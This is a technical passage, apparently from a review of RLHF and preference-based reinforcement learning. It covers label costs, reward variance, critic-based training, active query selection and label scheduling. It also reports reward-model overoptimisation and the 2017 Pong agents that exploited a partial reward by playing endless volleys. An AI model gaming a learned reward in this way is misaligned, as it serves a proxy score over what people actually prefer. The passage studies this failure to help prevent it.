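| Labels | Episodes | Cost in a simulator | Cost on a robot |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 121 | 12,100 | $133 | $1,210,121 |
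| 144 | 3,600 | $148 | $360,144 |
| 400 | 400 | $400 | $40,400 |
| 3,600 | 144 | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| 12,100 | 121 | $12,100 | $24,200 |

In the simulator, the cheapest option uses 121 labels. The agent would need 100 even with unlimited episodes, so extra episodes could save at most 21 more labels. On the robot, the best option in the table uses 3,600 labels and 144 episodes. Raters could provide that many labels by comparing several short clips from each episode, but labels drawn from so few episodes would probably be less informative than the formula assumes.

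The 2017 estimates of Christiano and colleagues, $36 for 5,000 labels and $25 for 50 million Atari steps, give a real rate of exchange:

$$\frac{\$36/5{,}000}{\$25/50{,}000{,}000} = 14{,}400.$$

One label therefore cost as much as about 14,000 steps, or 16 minutes of play. Using 100 fewer labels would have saved money only if the agent needed fewer than 1.44 million extra steps to make up for them.

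Human labels now often cost much more. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per human preference sample, based on what an earlier project spent on about 40,000 samples, and 1 to 2 cents per sample written and labelled by a language model. Simple judgements are cheaper than preferences between long answers. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people classified TikTok comments for about 8 cents each, at £9 an hour. *CAPE* (2025) assumes $5 to $15 per comparison. For 10,000 training examples, it compares $50,000 to $150,000 for annotation with $8,000 to $12,000 for computing. That annotation cost covers one comparison per example, but the paper also assumes five, which would make the cost five times as large.

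An episode can also cost far more than an Atari step. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, with up to 64 turns per episode. One run used 102,400 episodes and an estimated 342 H100 GPU-hours, or about 12 GPU-seconds per episode. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, an episode costs about 1 cent, excluding the cost of the computers the agent practised on. One human preference label, at the 2026 estimate, would then cost as much as about 130 to 155 episodes, while a synthetic label would cost only as much as one or two.

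On a physical robot, the cost of an episode includes the operator's time, wear and the risk of damage. A 1% chance of a $5,000 repair adds $50 to every attempt. At 15 steps a second, one robot would need 39 days of nonstop running to take 50 million steps. It therefore makes sense to collect more labels per episode and to plan in a learned model of the environment, as in *UBP2*. If a failure could injure someone, a strict limit on risky episodes is safer than putting a price on the risk, because with a price, cheaper labels or faster learning could justify the risk.

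For language models, a developer can also choose how many responses to generate for each label. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), in which a rater picks the best of $N$ responses, recommends a larger $N$ when human labels are scarce and a smaller $N$ when labels are cheap and generation is the bottleneck. A larger $N$ makes each choice more informative but gives the rater more work. Finding the best of $N$ responses by knockout tournament takes $N-1$ comparisons, or seven for eight responses. The paper gives the number of comparisons as about $\log_2 N$, which is actually the number of rounds.

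### Why a more accurate reward model can train more slowly

Better feedback can sometimes reduce the number of episodes an agent needs. When Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, human labels worked significantly better than simulated ones, apparently because they had asked the raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Standing is a useful step towards walking, so rewarding it helped the agent learn. The simulated labels matched the true reward exactly, so the advantage of the human labels came from what the raters looked for.

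More labels usually make a reward model more accurate, meaning it ranks more pairs of responses correctly. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that how quickly a policy improves depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are, as well as on its accuracy. Policy training makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, and these changes are small when the scores are close together.

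They measure this with the *reward variance*, which is how much the reward model's scores vary across the responses that the policy is likely to write. Suppose one reward model gives three equally likely responses 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the responses correctly, but the second has a variance 1,600 times smaller. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

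$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

Other things being equal, the minimum time is about 12 times as long for the second model. The theorem applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, and it covers policies that generate responses one token at a time. It assumes exact updates with a very small step size.

A second theorem shows that, for a simplified policy that stores a separate probability for every response, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model only needs to score one good response much higher than all the others. A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy, because one that clearly separates the responses of one language model may give nearly equal scores to those of another.

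Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A larger reward model acted as the true reward and labelled the training pairs. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public data set. They also made a perfectly accurate but poor teacher by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale. The figures for four of them are:

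| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the public data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned from the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from the public data | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation doesn't establish a general rule, because there were only six models and the squeezed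 one was built to make accuracy look unhelpful.

Accuracy mattered more in longer runs. With a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall (overoptimisation). In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the highest-variance model produced the largest gains in its own score but was too inaccurate to produce the best policy. A developer who wants to save episodes should therefore check how widely a reward model's scores vary on the current policy's responses before buying more labels. The mixture of training pairs doubled the variance in this experiment, from 0.314 to 0.630.

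### Learning more from each episode

A developer can also save episodes by changing the training algorithm. PPO, a common one, trains a *critic*, a network that predicts how much more reward the agent will collect from its current position. PPO uses these predictions to identify which actions turned out better than expected. GRPO, a popular alternative, has no critic and instead runs a group of episodes from the same starting point, then compares each result with the group's average.

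Wei and colleagues compared the two in more than 1,200 training runs. The critic makes each update less noisy, so the agent needs fewer episodes per update, but errors in its predictions can push the updates in the wrong direction. They describe the result with

$$\text{accuracy of an update} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

where $B$ is the *batch size*, the number of episodes per update, and $\nu$ measures the noise. The accuracy is the cosine of the angle between the update and the ideal direction, so 1 is perfect. A larger batch removes noise, but it can't raise the accuracy above $c$, the ceiling set by systematic errors.

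Suppose an algorithm with a critic has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while one without has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 episodes per update, accuracy is 0.57 with the critic and 0.30 without it. With 10,000 episodes, it is 0.80 with the critic and 0.95 without it. The two algorithms are equally accurate at 1,500 episodes per update.

The experiments mostly followed this pattern. For the agents that typed commands, PPO with 128 episodes per update matched GRPO with 512 and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours, compared with 342 for GRPO. With 2,048 episodes per update, the two performed equally well and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute. The critic was more useful in longer tasks. In a simulated pendulum task with 5-step episodes, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at a batch size of 4. With 200-step episodes, it did so at a batch size of 65,536.

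The fourfold saving in episodes for the command-typing agents is probably an upper estimate. Over 200 updates, PPO used 25,600 episodes and GRPO used 102,400, but Wei and colleagues first trained PPO's critic with 250 updates of 64 episodes each. If those 16,000 episodes were all new, GRPO used only about two and a half times as many episodes as PPO. The comparison also uses only one training run per setting.

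The rewards in these experiments came from simulator scores, checks of final answers to mathematics problems, and hidden tests of whether the agent had completed its task, not from a reward model learned from preferences. The critics also received information that the policy did not, such as reference solutions or the tests themselves. A critic for preference training would usually have no reference solution and would have to predict the scores of an imperfect reward model. It might still reduce the number of episodes needed, but these results don't show by how much.

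### What neither budget can supply

A learned reward model would also limit how much extra episodes can help. Larger batches and longer training bring the policy closer to maximising the learned reward, but they don't correct the reward model's mistakes. Suppose raters have never seen a delivery robot block a doorway. Their labels would then fit both a reward function that penalises blocking doorways and one that ignores it. A million more episodes can show how often the robot blocks doorways and how much time this saves, but not whether people mind.

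Unlabelled episodes can help when the software has a reason to apply existing labels to new behaviour. VOTP did this with ten labels by assuming that similar movements deserve similar judgements. That assumption adds information about preferences that the episodes don't contain, but it fails when people care about a small difference, such as whether the robot stopped just before the doorway or just inside it.

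Extra labels can't make up for behaviour that the agent never produces, as on Montezuma's Revenge, or that its recordings hardly contain, as in Yang and colleagues' corner task.

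## Which comparisons should people be asked to make?

The most useful comparisons are about behaviour the current policy produces, and have answers the reward model can't yet predict. Searching for such comparisons, known as *active querying*, can reduce the number of labels needed, but some selection rules have done no better than choosing pairs at random, and a few have done worse.

### The value of an answer

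Ideally, software would pick the question whose answer should improve the agent most. In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues describe this as maximising the *expected value of information*. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$, one can write it as

$$\text{value}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\big[\,J_y(\pi_y) - J_y(\pi)\,\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_y$ is the policy after retraining with answer $y$, and $J_y$ is the expected true reward given that answer. A question that can't change the agent's behaviour is worth nothing, however uncertain the answer. Suppose a delivery robot takes a shortcut across lawns, and there is a 50% chance that raters would object. If they do, the robot switches to the pavement and gains 4 points. If they don't, nothing changes, so the question is worth 2 points on average.

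Calculating this value for a realistic agent is impractical because it requires training a new policy for every possible answer to every candidate question. With 1,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, choosing one question would take 2,000 training runs. Practical rules instead estimate how much the reward model would learn from an answer, without estimating how the policy would change as a result.

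Christiano and colleagues used *ensemble disagreement*. They trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the labels, so that the models would differ most where the labels left room for doubt. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed raters the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. PEBBLE normally uses *entropy*, which favours pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to even. The entropy of a prediction $p$ is

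$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use *information gain*, a rule from earlier work. It takes the entropy of the models' average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of their separate predictions.

In the invented example below, three reward models predict how likely a rater is to prefer the left-hand clip. The clips in pair 1 show almost identical deliveries. In pair 2, the robot in the left-hand clip delivers more parcels but bumps into a bin.

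| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Model 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average prediction | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Entropy of the average, in bits | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Variance of the predictions | 0 | 0.105 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0 | 0.36 |

Entropy selects pair 1, although all three models predict that the rater is equally likely to prefer either clip, so neither answer would favour one model over another. Disagreement and information gain select pair 2, where the models penalise a collision by different amounts. If the three models were equally credible beforehand and the rater prefers the right-hand clip, model 3's credibility rises from 33% to 76%.

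### Mixed results with simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues compared random choice with their rule, which selects the comparisons their reward predictors disagree about most. They used 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. On some tasks, the agent performed worse with the rule than with random choice. They called the rule a "crude approximation" and left choosing comparisons by their expected value of information to future work.

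Four years later, Lee and colleagues compared random choice with two uncertainty rules, disagreement and entropy, using 1,400 simulated labels. Both uncertainty rules beat random choice on the walking four-legged robot. They did no better than random choice on the two simpler walking and running tasks, as Ibarz and colleagues had seen earlier in Atari games. With the robot arm, the rule hardly mattered for closing a drawer or opening a window, but the uncertainty rules generally did better on the other four tasks. Perhaps random pairs already cover most of what matters in an easy task.

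An ensemble of three may also be too small to measure uncertainty well, and larger ensembles are expensive because each member needs its own training. Zhou and Biyik developed a method called PreferenceEKF that needs only one network. Their reward network has two hidden layers of 64 units, so it has over 4,000 weights between those layers alone. Tracking how errors in every pair of these weights are related would take a table of more than 16 million numbers. The method assumes that the useful changes to the weights lie along just 200 directions:

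$$\theta = \theta_* + Az.$$

Here $\theta_*$ is a starting set of weights, $A$ holds the directions, and $z$ is a list of 200 numbers. After each label, an extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the best estimate of $z$ and the uncertainty around it. The software can then draw 100 plausible reward models from this distribution without training each one separately. A small labelled set usually supplies the starting weights and directions, but random directions also work if there is no such set.

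Zhou and Biyik tested this with 60 simulated labels on each of 12 tasks, including walking, twirling a pen with a robot hand and navigating a maze. The baselines were an ensemble of five networks and three other ways of estimating a network's uncertainty. Averaged over the tasks, PreferenceEKF predicted unseen labels at least as well as the best baseline. It trained about 5 times as fast as the ensemble and over 40 times as fast as the slowest method. It also did best when every method used only five sampled models.

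The choice of rule also mattered. Only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five methods, while disagreement and entropy each did worse with at least one. Information gain can also guide exploration with language models. But the better predictions didn't lead to clearly better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on recorded data with the learned rewards, the policies from all the active methods earned similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward. None of the methods fitted crowdsourced labels well.

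### Questions about behaviour the agent has left behind

A reward model can improve without helping the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple task where an agent must cross a flat space to a goal as quickly as possible. They gave PEBBLE eight labels on pairs of five-step clips. Both random and disagreement-based selection typically picked clips of movements in places the current policy no longer visited. The labels gave the reward model information about those places but gave the agent little help with its next move.

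Methods like PEBBLE are prone to this because they store old experience and select clips from it. The remedy of Hu and colleagues, called QPA, changes three things:

- Raters compare random pairs of clips from the most recent episodes, usually the last 10, where the standard setup keeps 100.
- Half of the steps used to train the policy also come from those recent episodes, where the reward model should be most accurate. The other half come from the whole store.
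- The software cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips from each labelled pair and gives them all the original label.

They justify this focus with an error bound. If the learned reward is wrong by $\varepsilon$ on average over the situations that the current policy meets, the error in the policy's estimated long-term value is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha,$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before, and $\alpha$ is the error from estimating long-term value with a network. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 per step can grow to an error of 1. Mistakes about situations the policy never meets don't appear in the bound. However, the bound covers only the value of the current policy, and an agent also has to find out whether something else would be better.

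Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and SURF, using simulated raters and five runs per task. Some of their results are:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 | 660 |
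| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 79.6% | 50.0% | 84.4% | 100% |

On the walking task, QPA scored higher than PEBBLE with 60% fewer labels (60 rather than 150), but scores varied so much between runs that the difference could be luck. QPA's lead was much more convincing when both methods had 60 labels. On the running task, QPA with 600 labels roughly equalled PEBBLE with 1,000. On the door task, QPA's advantage was small compared with the variation between runs.

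QPA also reduced the number of episodes needed, though the paper shows this in learning curves and doesn't give a figure. On some four-legged tasks, the agent initially learned faster than one trained on the true reward, then stopped improving once the labels ran out. When labels continued throughout training, the QPA agent often stayed ahead, and on the running task it reached a higher final score than the agent trained on the true reward. Hu and colleagues suggest that the learned reward contained information about the longer-term effects of an action, much as Christiano and colleagues suggested in 2017.

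Adding only the recent-clips rule to PEBBLE considerably improved performance on three walking and running tasks, so the gains didn't come only from the extra clips. QPA did worse when 20% or 50% of the questions came from the whole store. But if too few episodes are kept, raters have little to compare because the clips come from nearly identical attempts.

QPA chooses its questions without measuring uncertainty, but its agent still explores. Performance suffered when Hu and colleagues removed the part of the learning algorithm that encourages varied actions. An agent can therefore try unfamiliar behaviour while raters judge what it has just tried. However, misalignment probably doesn't explain why choosing questions by disagreement gave poor results in 2017, because the algorithms in those experiments learned from recent behaviour and the clips came from it too.

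### How long the clips should be

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per label but less per frame. In the robot tasks, comparing single steps would have taken many more labels to reach the same performance. In Atari games, raters often found longer clips easier to compare because they showed more context. Lee and colleagues found that the four-legged robot learned more from longer clips than from single steps. They used 50-step clips for walking and running, and 10-step clips for the robot arm.

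When a rater chooses between two 50-step clips, the choice doesn't identify which of the 100 steps mattered, so the reward model has to infer this. Comparing two single steps removes that ambiguity, but the rater may not be able to tell whether a raised leg is the start of a stride or of a fall.

QPA tries to get more training data from each label by cutting the 50-step clips into pieces of 35 to 45 steps after the rater has judged them. It assumes that the rater's preference still holds for the pieces. This is reasonable if the robot walks better throughout one clip, but if that clip won because the robot stumbled at the end of the other, the label may be wrong for pieces that leave out the stumble. Hu and colleagues found that cutting helped on most tasks but not all, and that making 100 pieces per label was not reliably better than making 20.

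### Choosing prompts for a language model

For a language model, choosing comparisons also means choosing prompts. Theorists often treat this as a *contextual dueling bandit*. A bandit problem is a series of single decisions with uncertain rewards. Here the context is the prompt, and the duel is a comparison between two responses to it. Since each episode is one decision, there is no environment to learn, and theorists can concentrate on labels.

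*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) proves that when labels are scarce, choosing prompts at random can produce a policy that falls short of the best one by a constant amount. This might happen if, for example, only 1% of prompts reveal whether people value a certain quality. A random sample of 50 prompts would then have about a 60% chance of including none of those.

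Their algorithm, APO, looks for pairs that differ in ways earlier pairs haven't covered. Write $\phi(x,a)$ for the list of $d$ features that describes response $a$ to prompt $x$. The practical version of APO scores each pair by

$$b = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}, \qquad z = \phi(x,a) - \phi(x,a'), \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{earlier pairs}} z_s z_s^\top.$$

$V$ adds up the differences that raters have already judged, and $\lambda$ is a small starting value. Suppose the only features are length and politeness, $\lambda$ is 1, and raters have judged 100 pairs that differed by one unit of length and were equally polite. Another such pair scores $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1. A pair that differs only by one unit of politeness scores 1, so APO chooses the politeness pair.

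No algorithm can do arbitrarily well by choosing cleverly. Das and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the gap between the learned policy and the best one after $T$ labels is at least of order

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

This bound holds when the possible actions are the corners of a $d$-dimensional cube, so that each action amounts to $d$ yes-or-no choices. After $T$ labels, the weight of each choice is uncertain by roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the possible losses from the $d$ choices add up. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many labels, as does keeping the gap the same when the number of features doubles. APO matches this rate apart from a logarithm and a factor of about $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is again the largest value of 1/slope. With a reward range of 5, $\sqrt{\kappa}$ is about 12. Active querying can thus avoid the constant gap that random prompts may leave,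 but it can't make the gap shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$.

In one experiment, Das and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the simulated rater. They had 5,000 possible comparisons. A reward model trained on 250 comparisons chosen by APO was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 chosen at random. The policy trained using 500 comparisons chosen by APO beat the best policy trained using randomly chosen ones 60% of the time.

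A test on general dialogue with a model of about 2 billion parameters also gave a win rate of 60%, with 2,000 labels for each method. A larger reward model acted as the rater and the final judge. But the researchers designed the pool to show why selection matters, using 4,500 pairs with similar scores, 2,500 with moderate differences and 1,000 with large ones. The advantage could be smaller with an ordinary set of prompts.

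A developer can also choose all the pairs before anyone labels them, as *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) proposes, which lets raters work in parallel. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that many papers analyse one algorithm and run a more practical one, so proofs about any of these methods need some caution. For example, the practical version of APO chooses pairs in batches and uses a simpler measure of uncertainty than the main proof does.

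### Skipping the predictable answers

Once a model can predict an answer, a developer may not need to pay for it. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, ask for a label only when uncertainty is above a threshold, as Wu and Sun do. They also assume that the best response to any prompt beats every worse response by at least $\Delta$ points. For a reward that is linear in $d$ features, they prove that

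$$\text{regret} = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \text{labels} = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}\right).$$

Neither bound grows with the number of rounds. Once the estimated rewards are accurate to well within $\Delta$, the algorithm picks the best response every time and needs no more labels. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Das and colleagues, which allows differences between actions to be as small as the remaining uncertainty. With language models, $\Delta$ could be tiny, because two responses may differ only by a comma. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the bound on labels. The developer also has to know $\Delta$ or find a suitable value by trial and error.

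The practical version, ADPO, uses direct preference optimisation, so the language model doubles as the reward model. It requests a label if the predicted rewards of two responses differ by less than 1.5, which means that the predicted choice is less certain than about 82% to 18%. Otherwise it treats its own prediction as the label. (One equation in the paper has this rule the wrong way round, but the reported label counts fit the version given here.)

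Ji and colleagues tested ADPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with a public set of about 62,000 labelled pairs. The score is an average over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness:

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary method, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Ordinary method, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
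| ADPO without predicted labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO scored slightly higher than the ordinary method with about half as many labels. Much of that saving didn't require active querying, because stopping the ordinary method at 35,700 labels lowered its score by only 0.06 points. Selection without predicted labels did slightly worse than the ordinary method stopped early, so the gain seems to come from training on labels the model predicted confidently. Most of the gain was on the truthfulness benchmark, and ADPO did worse on mathematics and general knowledge. With a lower threshold and 16,000 labels, it scored 20.4 on mathematics, down from 27.9 before preference training. None of these benchmarks measures whether people prefer the model's responses.

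*ActiveDPO* (2025) also uses the language model itself to choose the pairs, but its selection rule comes from a theory that allows nonlinear rewards. Using the language model avoids relying on a separate reward model, whose uncertainty may have little to do with what the language model still has to learn.

### Writing better pairs to compare

Instead of choosing among existing pairs, a developer can generate responses that are more useful to compare. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, show that the information in a label is proportional to

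$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)\,(g_A - g_B)(g_A - g_B)^\top,$$

where $g$ lists how much a response's reward would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. The product of the two probabilities is the slope of the logistic curve, so it is largest when the responses are equally good. But two copies of the same response would be useless despite being equally good, because $g_A - g_B$ would be zero. The ideal pair is therefore similar in quality and different in the ways that the model's parameters can express.

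PILAF writes half of its pairs in the usual way, with both responses from the current policy. For the other half, it exaggerates the policy's departure from the original model in one response and reduces it in the other. If $h$ is the score that the policy gives to each possible next token and $h_0$ is the original model's score, the two responses use

$$(1+\beta)h - \beta h_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-\beta)h + \beta h_0,$$

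where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token that scores 3 under the policy and 1 under the original model gets 3.2 in one response and 2.8 in the other. A rater's choice then shows whether the policy should continue in the direction it has been moving. Feng and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this method, fitting the labels moves the policy in almost the same direction as maximising the true reward minus the penalty would.

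They tested PILAF on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model of the same size as the simulated rater. All the methods started from the same policy after one round of ordinary training. After a second round, the results were:

| How the pairs were written | True reward | Distance from the original model | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
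| Best and worst of 8, by the policy's own estimate | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| One from the policy, one from the original model | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training, which Feng and colleagues count as a saving of over 40% in labels and computing. But the simulated rater labelled every pair before the round began, so a developer would save labels only by ordering fewer in advance. PILAF also takes 1.5 times as much computing to generate a pair, because half of its pairs require running both models. With 40% fewer pairs, generating responses would take only about 10% less computing in total.

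When new labels arrived after every training step, PILAF's final reward was −4.88, barely higher than the −4.96 from ordinary sampling, but its policy stayed closer to the original model, at a distance of 15.4 compared with 21.5. PILAF's advantage in reward was larger when both methods started from a policy that had overfitted an old set of labels. Ordinary sampling moved this policy rapidly away from the original model with diminishing gains, while PILAF was unsteady at first but ended with a higher reward and a much smaller distance.

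## When should labels be collected, and how long can a policy train on them?

Labels seem to work best when raters give some before training and the rest during it, at a falling rate. A policy can train on one set of labels only until its behaviour becomes too unlike what the raters judged. After that, its score from the reward model keeps rising while its behaviour gets worse. More labels and a larger reward model both delay this point.

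### Labels gathered only at the start

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested agents whose simulated rater gave every label before training began, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves.

The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, probably because the early clips contained many lost points and few winning shots. An untrained player misses almost every ball. Once the agent could return the ball, most of what it did was unlike anything in the labelled clips. Clips from later games would have given the rater some winning shots to compare with the volleys.

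Collecting more labels at the start doesn't always solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that a reward model is usually simpler than the preferences it imitates, so no setting of its parameters is right everywhere, and fitting finds the one that works best on the labelled behaviour. For example, a straight line fitted to $y = x^2$ using unlimited points spread evenly between 0 and 1 predicts about 2.8 at $x = 3$, where the true value is 9. In the same way, unlimited labels on the starting policy's behaviour can leave the reward model wrong about a later policy.

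### Two schedules

In the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels came before training. After $T$ steps of training, Christiano and colleagues collected the rest at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}.$$

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reduces the labelling rate as training proceeds, to half after 2 million steps and a quarter after 6 million. For Atari games, it collects 500 labels before training the agent, and the rate then halves after 5 million steps and falls to a quarter after 15 million. The early labels are meant to make the reward model fairly accurate from the beginning, because an agent that trains on an untrained one may learn a bad policy that it never recovers from. Later labels are needed to keep the reward model up to date with the agent's new behaviour. In Atari, training the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels gave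 the new ones enough weight, and by the end of a run, all labels from roughly the first 8 million steps had been dropped.

The contractors didn't follow the schedule exactly. They worked at uneven rates, so too many labels could come from a narrow range of behaviour. The researchers give this as one possible reason why human labels in Atari often did only as well as 40% fewer simulated labels.

Ziegler and colleagues used a different formula for language models. Before episode $n$ of a run with $M$ episodes, they wanted to have

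$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{M}\right)^2\right)$$

labels, where $N_0$ is the number collected before training and $N$ is the total. Halfway through, $n/M$ is 1/2 and the last bracket equals $1 - 1/4$, so raters should have given 75% of the later labels. If 10,000 of 60,000 labels came first, for example, the total at that point would be 47,500. Training paused whenever the raters fell behind.

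The two schedules are similar in practice, assuming that $T$ counts the same steps as the 50 million in an Atari run:

| Share of training completed | Later labels collected, Atari schedule | Later labels collected, Ziegler and colleagues |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 52% | 44% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 89% | 94% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, each time after the same number of new labels. They collected labels faster early in the run, so about 14 of those updates fell in the first half. Each update started from the original language model and used every label collected so far.

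### When online labels were worth the trouble

Online collection made no clear difference when Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write in a certain style. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline policies tied on positive text, and the online policy won 52% of comparisons on descriptive text. Online collection made a larger difference for summaries. With 60,000 labels each, the online policy won 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts.) The researchers suggest that the style tasks needed very little data.

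The evidence for summaries is weaker than these percentages suggest, because results varied a lot between training runs. On Reddit posts, a policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. The raters also favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the original, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check. The online policy may have won partly because it learned to copy better.

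Online collection made label quality harder to control, because the reward model might already have learned from a careless rater's labels by the time anyone noticed. A fault in any part of the system also stopped the whole run. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches: collect labels, train the reward model, keep it fixed while training the policy, then collect labels on the new policy's outputs.

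In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) similarly updated their reward models and policies with fresh human labels about once a week. A survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), also concludes that online or active collection uses a limited labelling budget more efficiently than a fixed data set does.

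### How long one reward model lasts

The standard measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and its score counted as the true reward. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised policies against these smaller models and measured how the true reward changed.

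They measured how far a policy had moved from the original model by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$K = \text{average of } \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and the average is over the policy's own responses. Suppose the original model has ten equally likely responses and the policy gives only five of them, equally often. Each of the five is twice as likely under the policy as under the original model, so the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

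With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the true reward gained by reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model. Gao and colleagues also tested *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy alone, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its gain followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

They worked out the second formula from samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

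In both formulas, the reward rises, peaks and falls. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $x$ is the distance as a fraction of $d^*$, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = x\,(1 - \log x).$$

This gives a rough guide to the useful number of episodes. In these experiments, without a penalty for moving away, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The distance $d$ therefore grew roughly in proportion to the amount of training:

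| Training, relative to the best length | Share of the best possible gain |
|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 0% |
| 3 | −30% |

Stopping at half the best length loses 15% of the gain, while training for twice the best length loses 39%. At about 2.7 times the best length, the policy is no better than the original model. A developer who is unsure of the best length should therefore err toward stopping early. The formula probably fails very close to the starting point, and other training settings could change how quickly the policy's distance from the original model grows.

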